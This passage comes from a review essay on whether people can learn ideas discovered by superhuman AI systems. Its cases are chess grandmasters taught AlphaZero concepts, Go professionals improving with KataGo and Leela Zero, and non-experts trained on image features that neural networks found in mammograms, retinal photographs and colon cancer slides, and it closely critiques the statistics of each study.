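All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The published paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be correct if the final score were 7 out of 16. The earlier version gives the final score as 44%, which also matches 7 out of 16. One puzzle seems to have been dropped from the count without the gain being updated.

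### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One of the concepts that a grandmaster apparently learned shows what these puzzles demanded. (In chess notation, B stands for bishop, N for knight and Q for queen, followed by the square the piece moves to. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8. A move with no piece letter is a pawn move, x marks a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black.)

In a puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black drives the bishop away with 9...h6, it retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

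That difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, which exposes the queen to attack from a bishop. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4, gives up the queen and recaptures the bishop. White now has a knight and a bishop for the queen, which is 6 points against 9 by the usual count. White has no quick checkmate to make up for this and just continues developing. White stands better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

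Another puzzle for the same concept looks very different. White plays the quiet 21.Qd2 and later, in one variation, sacrifices the b-pawn by pushing it to b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster saw several uses for the queen move, such as protecting a pawn and preparing b4, but called the b4 idea "not natural". The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's ideas in both positions, and solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept. After the teaching phase, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

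Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They also built a graph linking the concept to ones with human names, and found connections to space and to recapturing pieces. These connections fit the examples, but knowing them would be little help in finding 9.Bg5.

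*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that the grandmasters were missing a concept. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea. The paper suggests that strong players often notice such ideas but reject them, either because they miss a critical move several steps later or because comparing ideas is harder than finding them. On this account, AlphaZero calculates better than the grandmasters but may not know anything they don't. However, an hour with a dozen puzzles doesn't improve anyone's calculation much, so if the improvement in the third phase is real, something else must have changed. The players may have learned which lines are worth calculating. Knowing this is part of having a chess concept, but they could also have learned it as a very general lesson.

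The grandmasters did not learn every concept. The earlier version of the paper gives an example in which AlphaZero's ideas included pushing pawns to g4 and a4. The grandmaster missed 18.a4, and the researchers mention overthinking as a possible reason. Someone who has just studied a run of strange solutions may well distrust a plain pawn move. The puzzle may also have been unusually hard, or four examples may not have been enough. All 13 concepts had passed the teachability filter, so a lesson that works for a network may not work for a person. The network could go through its prototypes 50 times, with a precise correction after each one.

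Overthinking could reasonably explain a low score, but other accidents can raise scores. A player who learned nothing and solved a quarter of all puzzles on average would score zero out of four and then at least two out of four about one time in 12. Across 13 concepts, that should happen about once. The success with the bishop concept could be that one case, so the evidence for learning has to come from all the scores together.

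### How much the scores can support

Before the teaching, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles, or 25%. Afterwards they solved 24 of 51, or 47%. If their chance of solving a puzzle had not changed and each puzzle were an independent trial, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance roughly two or three times in 100.

The result depends heavily on the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 of 40 (33%) to 19 of 39 (49%), and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. Leaving out the player who improved most is a harsh test, but an appropriate one for a result based on four people. A simple count of concepts is also inconclusive. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, and ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

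Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence than this. They give an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The average is correct, since (24 − 13) / 13 ≈ 0.85. But the standard error, which measures how much such an average would typically vary by chance, is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

The changes in score across the 13 concepts must add up to a gain of 11 puzzles. Scores fell on two concepts by at least one puzzle each, so the eight concepts where scores rose must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them.

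| Change in puzzles solved | Number of concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5 | +10 |
| +1 | 3 | +3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 |

These changes have a standard deviation of 1.14. Dividing by the square root of 13 gives a standard error of 0.32, or 0.30 with a different formula for the standard deviation. Any other arrangement that fits the published counts is more spread out, so its standard error is larger. The researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't trace the source of 0.12. It might come from a different calculation or an error.

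With a standard error of 0.12, the true improvement would probably lie between about 0.6 and 1.1 puzzles out of four. With 0.32, the range is about 0.15 to 1.5. That still excludes zero, so the correction doesn't overturn the finding, but the teaching could have had a large effect or hardly any. The corrected calculation still treats the 13 concepts as independent, although three or four of them came from each player. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

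### What else could have raised the scores

Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something broader than the concepts. By the end of the second phase they had seen a dozen or more solutions, and many were quiet or odd moves that go against ordinary principles. A player who concluded only that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles would do better on the next set.

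Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call it priming. They argue that top players should be harder to prime than weaker ones because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This argument has some force, but the natural move is often good in an ordinary game, whereas these puzzles came from a process that favours moves an earlier AlphaZero rarely found. Even a world champion could benefit from learning to look beyond natural moves here. The first grandmaster's jump from 0 to 5 is consistent with learning the concepts, but also with starting from natural moves and then adjusting.

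A control group could separate the two explanations. The experiment with student networks had one, in which students studied random positions, but the human experiment did not. World champions are scarce, and the researchers preferred to use the players' time on more concepts because nobody knew in advance which ones people could learn. But each player received a different set of concepts, so the players could have served as each other's controls. The researchers could have also tested each grandmaster on puzzles from another player's set. Equal improvement on both sets would have suggested a general lesson, while greater improvement on the taught set would have been good evidence that the player had learned the concepts themselves.

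Uneven difficulty is less of a threat to the overall result. Random assignment means that neither phase should have had easier puzzles on average, and the calculations above already allow for such luck. But for a single concept with four puzzles in each phase, one easy puzzle can turn a failure into a success, so it is risky to say which eight concepts people can learn. According to the earlier version of the paper, some puzzles were also not very instructive, which may have lowered the scores.

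A puzzle counted as solved when the player agreed with AlphaZero. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but a player who finds a different move of almost equal value gets no credit. One grandmaster described one of AlphaZero's moves as "practically a wrong move". Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero looks for the optimal move, whereas people also choose moves that will trouble an opponent who is tired or short of time. Part of what the grandmasters learned may therefore have been AlphaZero's stylistic preferences. Marking a move wrong when the reasoning is wrong helps to exclude lucky guesses, but a judge who knows which phase an answer came from might grade later answers more generously.

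Every puzzle contained a concept, so nobody checked whether the players could tell when a concept did not apply. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to find a property that good positions share and worse ones lack, then tested it on "nearby negatives". These are positions that follow the same good line until a weaker move loses the advantage. In one example, the property "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original positions perfectly but also held in a nearby negative, so it had nothing to do with why one side stood better. Properties proposed by Claude Fable 5 without further help averaged a score of only 3.1%. Grandmasters know too much about chess to rely on an irrelevant pawn, but they too had only four examples of each concept. Testing them on nearby negatives would have shown whether they had learned the concept or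 something that tends to accompany it.

It is also unknown how far the learning carries over to other positions or how long it lasts. Lomasov and colleagues observe that the study used only standard chess, so a concept might depend on familiar arrangements of pieces, as the knight outpost did in their transformer. The players took no further test weeks or months later, and a player can quickly forget an idea noticed in an afternoon, especially if they never use it in a game.

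The selection of concepts also limits the result. The filters rightly removed nearly all the candidates before any person saw them, since many were probably noise or fitted only one position. But some may have been real concepts that were hard to teach. The result therefore applies only to the few concepts that another network could learn from examples, not to the rest of what AlphaZero represents. The search was also limited to concepts that depend on few units.

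### Which grade the grandmasters reached

The third phase gave the players new positions and no advice, so if their improvement is real and came from the concepts, they did more than follow advice. Their comments explain individual moves, often very well, but no grandmaster stated a rule for identifying new cases of a concept. Even the researchers, who had the vector for each concept, could offer only loose descriptions.

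Deliberate recognition is the closest match, since players had two hours for 12 puzzles, or about ten minutes each, which was enough time to work through the variations step by step. The match is imperfect because the players had to find a move and never had to sort positions by concept. Someone can find the right move in a position without recognising that it belongs with three others. A sorting test that included lookalike positions would be simple to add.

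The study provides no evidence that the players perceived the concepts. It had no time pressure and no second task, and two hours of analysis is very different from recognizing something at a glance. The teaching also gave the players little chance to develop this kind of perception. In the second phase, they had one hour for all their puzzles, about five minutes for each, with four unlabelled examples per concept. Chess players normally learn to recognize what matters in a position over many years and thousands of games.

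## What players learn from superhuman engines without seeing inside them

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years, whereas the chess grandmasters had about five hours. They train with programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo, which mark a few good moves in any position, estimate the chance of winning after each, and show how the game would probably continue. Nobody has extracted concepts for the players, and they never see the network's activations, so they have to infer any concepts from the program's behaviour. They can't use these programs during professional matches, so a player whose moves in matches improve is doing more than following advice.

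### Better moves, mainly early in the game

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move out of 100, subtracting the percentage points of winning probability it lost compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning and her own gives her 49%, her move scores 97. Scores hardly rose between 1950 and 2016, then climbed steeply.

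Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that created a sequence no earlier game contained. This move tends to come later each year as the stock of recorded games grows, but after AlphaGo it started coming earlier. New moves had been noticeably worse than other moves, and after AlphaGo that difference almost disappeared. The table gives average move quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo.

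| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The paper's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but these figures only weakly support that. New moves improved by about half a point more than the rest. Only one of a game's first 60 moves counts as new, though, so this extra gain adds less than 0.01 points to an average improvement of about 0.6. A good new move might also make later moves easier to find, but the comparison doesn't measure that effect.

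Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement using Leela Zero to evaluate moves, so the result doesn't depend only on KataGo's evaluations. They studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. The average move lost 2.47 percentage points of winning probability before February 2017, when the first public program stronger than professionals came out, and 0.76 points less afterwards, a drop of about 30%. Errors that lost at least 10 points became a third less common. The improvement grew by roughly 0.12 points per quarter, which is consistent with gradual learning. Nothing similar followed the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so extra practice with a computer can't be the whole explanation.

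Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the best. The bottom fifth reduced their losses by up to 49%, and the top tenth by up to 45%. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* also found that AI narrowed the gap between players of the same age in professional shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

How much players learn from an engine seems to depend on how much of its analysis they can see. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. From March 2016, these players could study AlphaGo's games but had to guess at the reasons for its moves, and their own moves barely improved. They improved markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017 and they could see its winning probabilities and planned continuations. Men doing military service,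 who had little access to the programs, hardly improved over the same period.

The researchers conclude that players need to see an AI's reasoning, not just its actions. But a winning probability is still an output, and it doesn't explain why a move is good. Leela Zero also let players analyse any position as often as they liked, including those from their own games, whereas AlphaGo had left them a limited set of games to study. Players could therefore have improved through far more practice and feedback, without understanding the program's reasons. The comparison with soldiers has a similar weakness, because soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month and had less time to practise in general.

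### New corner patterns and old openings

Go players learn joseki, standard exchanges in the corners of the board that leave both sides about equally well off. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves in the corner where play began, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most common after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of games. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13% a year to as much as 37%.

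A concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The index equals 1/n when n patterns are equally common, so this is like going from about 200 equally common patterns to 20. Novelty could rise at the same time because a pattern absent from earlier games can become very common within a year or two.

The best players changed the most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 67% of the corner patterns started by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think strong players are better at grasping why a pattern works and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but the top players may also just prepare more thoroughly. Professionals now spend less time on corner patterns during a game and more on later stages, which suggests that they have worked out the patterns beforehand.

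The change in openings after AlphaGo looks smaller when compared with four centuries of play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, classifying each by its first two moves. No new family of openings has appeared since AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. It changed much more in the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan abandoned openings that had been common for generations and tried radically different ones.

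Beheim's result doesn't contradict the finding that eight-move corner patterns changed quickly, because two moves are too few to reveal such a change. It does suggest that people had already discovered the broad outlines themselves. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered the human corner patterns during training. It later replaced some of them with its own patterns, which professionals now study. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that human moves have increasingly matched those of a similar program over the last 300 years, with a steep rise since 2017. In openings, then, the machine-only part seems to have been mostly better details within families that people already knew.

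### Tension across the board

Players may also have learned something about style that a list of openings can't capture. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. A player can deal with each part separately when tension is low, but not when it is high, because a move on one side may then decide whether stones on the other are captured.

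The calculation starts with KataGo's ownership map, which gives each point on the board a number from −1 (White will surely control it) to +1 (Black will). The researchers treat each connected chain of stones as one part of the board, and each patch of empty points whose ownership is in doubt as another. They then place an extra stone on a random empty point and ask KataGo for a new map. Suppose the stone shifts the average ownership around chain i by 0.2 and that of patch j by 0.3. The product of the two shifts is 0.06. They repeat this with other random stones, five in all, and average the products. If the two parts have nothing to do with each other, the products tend to cancel out. The strength of the link between them is:

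w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the shifts, d is the distance between the parts, and L is a range that shrinks as the board fills up. The factors Eᵢ and Eⱼ strengthen links between chains that are close to capture, and links to large patches. The 19 is the width of the board in points.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It can be found by giving every part a score of 1, then repeatedly replacing each score with the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores. The eigenvalue is the average factor by which the scores are eventually multiplied at each step. With three chains and links of strength 0.5, tension is 0.5 if only two chains are linked, 0.71 if the first is linked to the second and the second to the third, and 1 if all three are linked to each other. Tension therefore reflects entanglement across many parts as well as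 the strength of any single link.

Cerioli and colleagues compared professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period, by adding up the average tension over the first 200 moves. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. Better play in general doesn't explain this, because tension falls as skill rises from beginner to expert. Beginners get into crowded local fights that leave many stones in danger.

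The early start doesn't fit the paper's title well, since AlphaGo's victory came eight years later. The researchers point out that 2008 roughly coincides with early search programs such as Crazy Stone. But these were far too weak to teach professionals much, and Choi and colleagues' study of move quality found no benefit from Crazy Stone even in 2015. The internet is another possible cause, since Beheim found that openings were already changing faster once players around the world could meet online. AI may well have caused the peak, but it probably didn't cause the whole rise.

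It is also unclear what the extra tension consists of. Cerioli and colleagues describe it as coordination across the whole board, like that of strong programs. But today's professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, play in contact with enemy stones more often, and capture more. These are small shifts toward the kind of play that raises tension among beginners. Professionals also don't handle the complexity as well as programs do. In balanced positions, their error rate climbs steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rate seems to stay low. Players may have learned to enter positions that programs tend to choose without fully learning how to play them.

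### Memory, imitation or understanding

Three possible explanations for players' improvement make different predictions. Players could have memorised a program's openings move by move, learned to imitate its typical moves in familiar local shapes regardless of the rest of the board, or understood something that also helps in unfamiliar positions.

| Improvement to look for | Memorised openings | Imitated local moves | Understanding that carries over | What the data show |
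|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies after the opponent leaves the program's line | No | If the shape is familiar | Yes | Improved |
| Moves 21–50, when almost every whole-board position is new | No | If the shape is familiar | Yes | Improved |
| Moves that differ from the program's first choice | No | Little | Yes | Improved |
| Moves deep in the middle game | No | Little | Yes | Little or no improvement |

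The first three results come from a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if these had been played before AlphaGo. If players had only been copying sequences from such games, the novelty scores of their openings should have dropped sharply, but they hardly changed.

This is strong evidence against memorised openings as the only cause, but imitation is harder to rule out. By move 21 the whole-board position is almost certainly new, yet each corner may contain a pattern that both players have memorised. Players can also prepare for common deviations, because a program can show them the best reply to each. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, but some of these may have been KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Since the programs display several suggestions, a player could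 have learned such a move directly from one of them.

Choi and colleagues' study of move quality offers weak evidence that players learn particular moves. After 2017, the share of moves matching the program's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The share matching any of its top five choices rose by only 1.8 points more. Some of the younger players' extra progress therefore came from playing the program's first choice instead of another good move.

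Real understanding should be easiest to find in the middle game, where there is little to memorise. Shin and colleagues (2021) found no improvement in each player's 51st to 140th moves. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' extra gain averaged 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.05 over the first 180, which works out to only about 0.02 points per move over the 150 moves after the opening.

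These figures may understate players' progress. A mistake lowers the chance of winning more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided, so later mistakes do more damage when players come out of the opening on more equal terms. If their positions are also more entangled than before, as the tension study indicates, playing them equally well takes more skill. Nobody seems to have corrected for both effects at once.

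Professionals have learned more than a list of openings, and what they learned helps them in many early positions they have never seen. It isn't clear whether they have learned concepts that apply throughout the game. A direct test would be to show them pairs of positions with the same local shape, where stones elsewhere on the board make the program prefer different moves. A player who had only copied the program's moves for that shape would play the same move in both. Showing the positions briefly would also help determine whether players perceive the difference or have to work it out. Their faster play in corner patterns doesn't settle this, because recalling a prepared move is also quick.

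### A strategy handed down from machines

Game records can't show what players would have discovered without the programs. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people and a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link they crossed gained or lost them points. They could see only the links leading from their current position. Links worth 200 points were available early on, and a player who always took the best immediate reward could collect up to 2,000. Reaching the 400-point links meant first taking at least three losses of 50. A player who did so could then cross seven of these links and score 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

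The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations every player was human, and in the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were small neural networks that had learned the puzzle by trial and error. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. She watched that player solve four puzzle networks, copied each solution, and then tried the same network on her own. She knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Finally, she solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from her solutions.

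Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first people who could choose a teacher chose a machine. The strategy survived in every later generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations, and for a while in the other six. Between 30 and 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed populations could state the strategy in writing. Nobody told them the rule, and the researchers didn't pass on anyone's written answers, so they worked it out from moves, scores and practice.

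Players can't have done this by memorising solutions, because the final networks were new to each of them. The strategy carried over, but it can be stated as one short rule, to take the early losses, and everyone already knows the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. The experiment shows that people can learn a rule of this kind from a machine's behaviour, but not that they can learn a pattern with no short description. "Survived" is also a modest standard, because one successful player in a generation of eight was enough to meet it. The mixed populations' lead over the human-only ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the fourth, so the strategy may have been gradually disappearing.

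Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change human practice permanently. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to recognise. The researchers had to adjust the puzzle to meet these conditions. In pilot versions, people found simple strategies without help and failed to learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. In a computer simulation, adding machines made no lasting difference when learners picked their teachers at random, because good strategies were no more likely to spread than bad ones.

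The third condition could explain why Go players learned so little from AlphaGo's games alone. A move whose value appears 50 or 100 moves later doesn't look better than the alternatives. Leela Zero immediately showed the difference as a number, much as the scores did in the experiment.

By contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues class the discoveries of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as unlearnable. AlphaFold predicts these shapes far better than people can, but has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. The label may be premature, because the paper cites no attempt to teach people what AlphaFold has discovered. Biologists also have less reason to learn than professional Go players, because they can run AlphaFold whenever they want to know a protein's shape, while the players must compete without their programs.

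## Training people to see image features found by neural networks

Go players had to work out for themselves why a program's moves were good. Researchers working with medical images have tried to find the visible feature behind a network's predictions and then show it to people directly. Images are also a better test of perception than board games, because reading a scan mostly requires recognising a pattern, not calculating what happens next.

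### Labels, and being told where to look

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through practice, in telling stimuli apart. A well-known example is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. Biederman and Shiffrar report in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at the opening under each chick's tail for less than half a second. The job had a reputation for taking years to master. Horsey writes in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide and say they just see that a chick is male or female.

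Biederman and Shiffrar tested beginners on 18 pictures of male and female chicks. After being told about one simple distinguishing feature, the beginners quickly learned the task and did as well as professionals with many years of experience. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, conclude that finding the feature may be the hard part, and that using it is easy. However, judging 18 pictures is much easier than sorting 1,000 live chicks an hour. The beginners may also have recognized each chick's sex deliberately, by applying a rule to the picture.

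Someone who learns from labels alone guesses the label of each image and then finds out whether she was right. She has to discover both where to look and what to look for. An outline around the important area shows her where to look, and a description of the feature tells her both. A network can label any number of images, but a teacher can only point out a feature that somebody has already identified.

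### Learning to read mammograms from feedback

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, compared these kinds of teaching using mammograms (breast X-rays). "Deep learning" here means people learning from labelled examples, as networks do. Fourteen adults with no medical training studied each mammogram for as long as they liked, then decided whether it showed cancer. They heard a sound when they were right, and nobody told them what to look for. The cancer-free mammograms weren't easy to identify, since radiologists had found them suspicious enough to call the patients back.

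People trained in blocks of 48 images until they reached a d′ ("d prime") of at least 1.35 in three blocks in a row. This measure shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of which answer they favor. It is the rate of correctly detected cancers minus the rate of false alarms, after converting both to standard deviations. Guessing gives 0, while detecting 75% of cancers with 25% false alarms gives 1.35.

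In two smaller experiments, people could look at each mammogram again after answering, with an outline around the suspicious area. In the second, they also saw the diagnosis and an explanation of its terms.

| What people saw or heard after answering | People | Average blocks needed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they were right | 14 | 24.7 | about 1,190 |
| The same, plus an outline of the suspicious area | 11 | 14.9 | about 720 |
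| The same, plus the diagnosis and an explanation | 4 | 10.0 or 13.0 | 480 or 624 |

The last row has two values because the published figures conflict. Hegdé reports an average of 10.0 blocks for four people, but the reported minimum of 9, maximum of 22 and median of 10.5 imply an average of 13.

The outline probably helped, but it wasn't the only difference between the groups. Hegdé didn't assign people to the experiments at random, and the second and third groups saw the mammograms on a much sharper screen than the first. The last group had only four people, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation added anything. Four others dropped out before reaching the target, so labels may not work for everyone.

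The first group did learn where to look without being told. Before training, their eyes went to whatever stood out in the image. Afterwards they took less time and tended to look at the suspicious area just before answering. Training may also have changed how the images looked. In a further experiment, trained people rated how different two image fragments looked. One of them rated cancers as similar to each other and very different from harmless growths, although the physical differences were slight. But nobody gave ratings before training, and this person may have been rating the diagnosis rather than the appearance.

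Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) set a much harder task in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*. Many of their abnormal mammograms showed no visible lesion but came from women who had cancer in the other breast or who developed a visible cancer one to six years later. Radiologists can tell such images from normal ones somewhat better than chance after a glimpse, though they cannot point to anything wrong.

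Fifteen beginners saw about 6,470 mammograms in nine training sessions, and learned after each answer whether the image was normal. In the tests, each image appeared for half a second. Their average d′ was 0.27 before training, 0.38 just after it, and 0.26 about a week later. For someone with no preference for either answer, these scores correspond to about 55%, 57% and 55% correct. The differences between the three tests were not statistically significant.

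Nine people had scores that tended to rise during training, and the researchers analysed these "learners" separately. Their d′ rose by 0.21, with similar gains on images with and without visible lesions, but most of the gain had gone by the final test. Choosing learners this way makes an improvement more likely to appear, because the first two tests were on the same days as the first and last training sessions. Anyone who was tired on the first day and alert on the last would probably count as a learner and also improve between those tests. The researchers checked their method against simulated random answers, but these didn't include day-to-day changes in alertness.

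Raat and colleagues see the fading as evidence that people had tuned their vision to a pattern rather than learned a rule, because people would have remembered a rule. They also point out that radiologists' accuracy at a glance depends on how many cases they read in a year, not on their years of experience, which is a reasonable argument for regular practice. However, scores would also return to their starting point if people had hardly learned anything.

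The missing lesions can't be the only reason for the poor results, since people improved little on obvious cancers too. Half a second is also very little time for a beginner. But the two studies suggest that labels work best when there is something definite to find. Raat and colleagues describe a pigeon experiment that fits this. The birds learned to recognise tiny calcium deposits in patches of mammograms, but not to tell harmless masses from suspicious ones.

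### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Radiologists already knew what most of these cancers look like. Retinal photographs, which show the back of the eye, are a better test of whether people can learn something new from a network. Ophthalmologists had never learned to tell a patient's sex from them, and had little reason to try. A network trained on about 1.8 million photographs did this with an AUC of 0.97, which means that if one man's and one woman's photograph are picked at random, it gives the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time.

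Delavari and colleagues trained their own network on just 3,306 photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on new images from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection. To find out what it had learned, they made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its answers. These highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also used a second tool to alter photographs so that the network became more confident that the eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

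The researchers used these pictures to write down 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between men and women, such as men having more vessel branches. Nine of the 14 held up when tested on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again on 400 more. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for those five and for one that failed.

| Feature in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
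|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc (failed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The second test was necessary because picking the largest differences in a small sample tends to exaggerate them. All six differences shrank in it, and the optic disc's size, which had looked like one of the better clues, failed. The five remaining clues overlap, since the first three all reflect how extensive the vessel network is.

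These tests show that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but not that the network uses the differences. Heat maps are weak evidence that it does. Adebayo, Kim and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that scrambling a network's weights barely changes the heat maps that some tools produce. Delavari and colleagues use the maps only as a source of ideas. People can also find such differences without a network. Yamashita and colleagues, cited by Delavari and colleagues, measured about 40 features chosen from medical knowledge and combined them to classify sex with 77.9% accuracy, but did not correct for the number of features they tried.

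The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Training took about 15 minutes and began with a short illustrated presentation of the features. People then practiced on 50 pairs, each with one male and one female eye. They tried to pick the male eye and found out whether they were right. Before and after training, they took a test of 100 pairs without feedback.

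| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and ended at about two-thirds correct. The ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no advantage, much as experienced chick sexers did no better than beginners who knew the feature. Accuracy was higher during practice, perhaps because the practice pairs were clearer examples or because people relied on the feedback.

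The paper's summary gives a very large effect size for the ophthalmologists, d = 2.63. This d, which is different from d′, is the average gain (14.3 percentage points) divided by the typical spread between people's scores (about 5.4 points). It is large mainly because the ophthalmologists' scores were so similar, and they still got a third of the pairs wrong.

An AUC is the probability of ranking the male eye above the female eye in a random pair, so people's 66% can be compared with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the network had learned. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because people and the network could be right equally often for different reasons. The researchers could have checked whether both tended to get the same pairs wrong. There is also much more to learn, since the network trained on 1.8 million photographs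 would get about 97% of pairs right.

People may have used something beyond the five features. Based on the differences in the 400 photographs, someone using only the best feature would identify the male eye in about 58% of pairs. Someone who combined all five perfectly would reach about 65% if the features were independent. The features overlap, so the real limit is probably lower, yet people reached 66%. The test pairs may have shown the differences unusually clearly, or people may have picked up other clues during practice. The study didn't include a group that practised with labels but never saw the presentation. Such a group would have helped to settle this.

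The photographs stayed on the screen until people answered, so the results show deliberate recognition at most. Nobody tested them again weeks later.

### Tumour cells next to fat

Sex is a convenient test case, but identifying it from an image is of little use to a doctor. A feature seen in colon cancer could be more useful because it may help predict how long patients live. Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, already look for several warning signs in these tumours. Better predictions could help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy after surgery.

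In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from patients in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of colorectal cancer. The network reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 for five-year survival on two sets of new cases. Known factors, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

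To explain the rest, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and had a computer sort them into 200 groups of similar-looking patches, using a second network trained to judge how similar images are. Together, the amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the first network's scores. Pathologists then described the most informative groups. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers named it the tumour adipose feature (TAF).

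TAF is therefore a category that comes from a different network and correlates with the survival network's scores, not a concept vector taken from the survival network. The survival network may use the same pattern, or something that usually appears with it. The amount of TAF in a patient's slides still predicted survival on its own, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the full system's.

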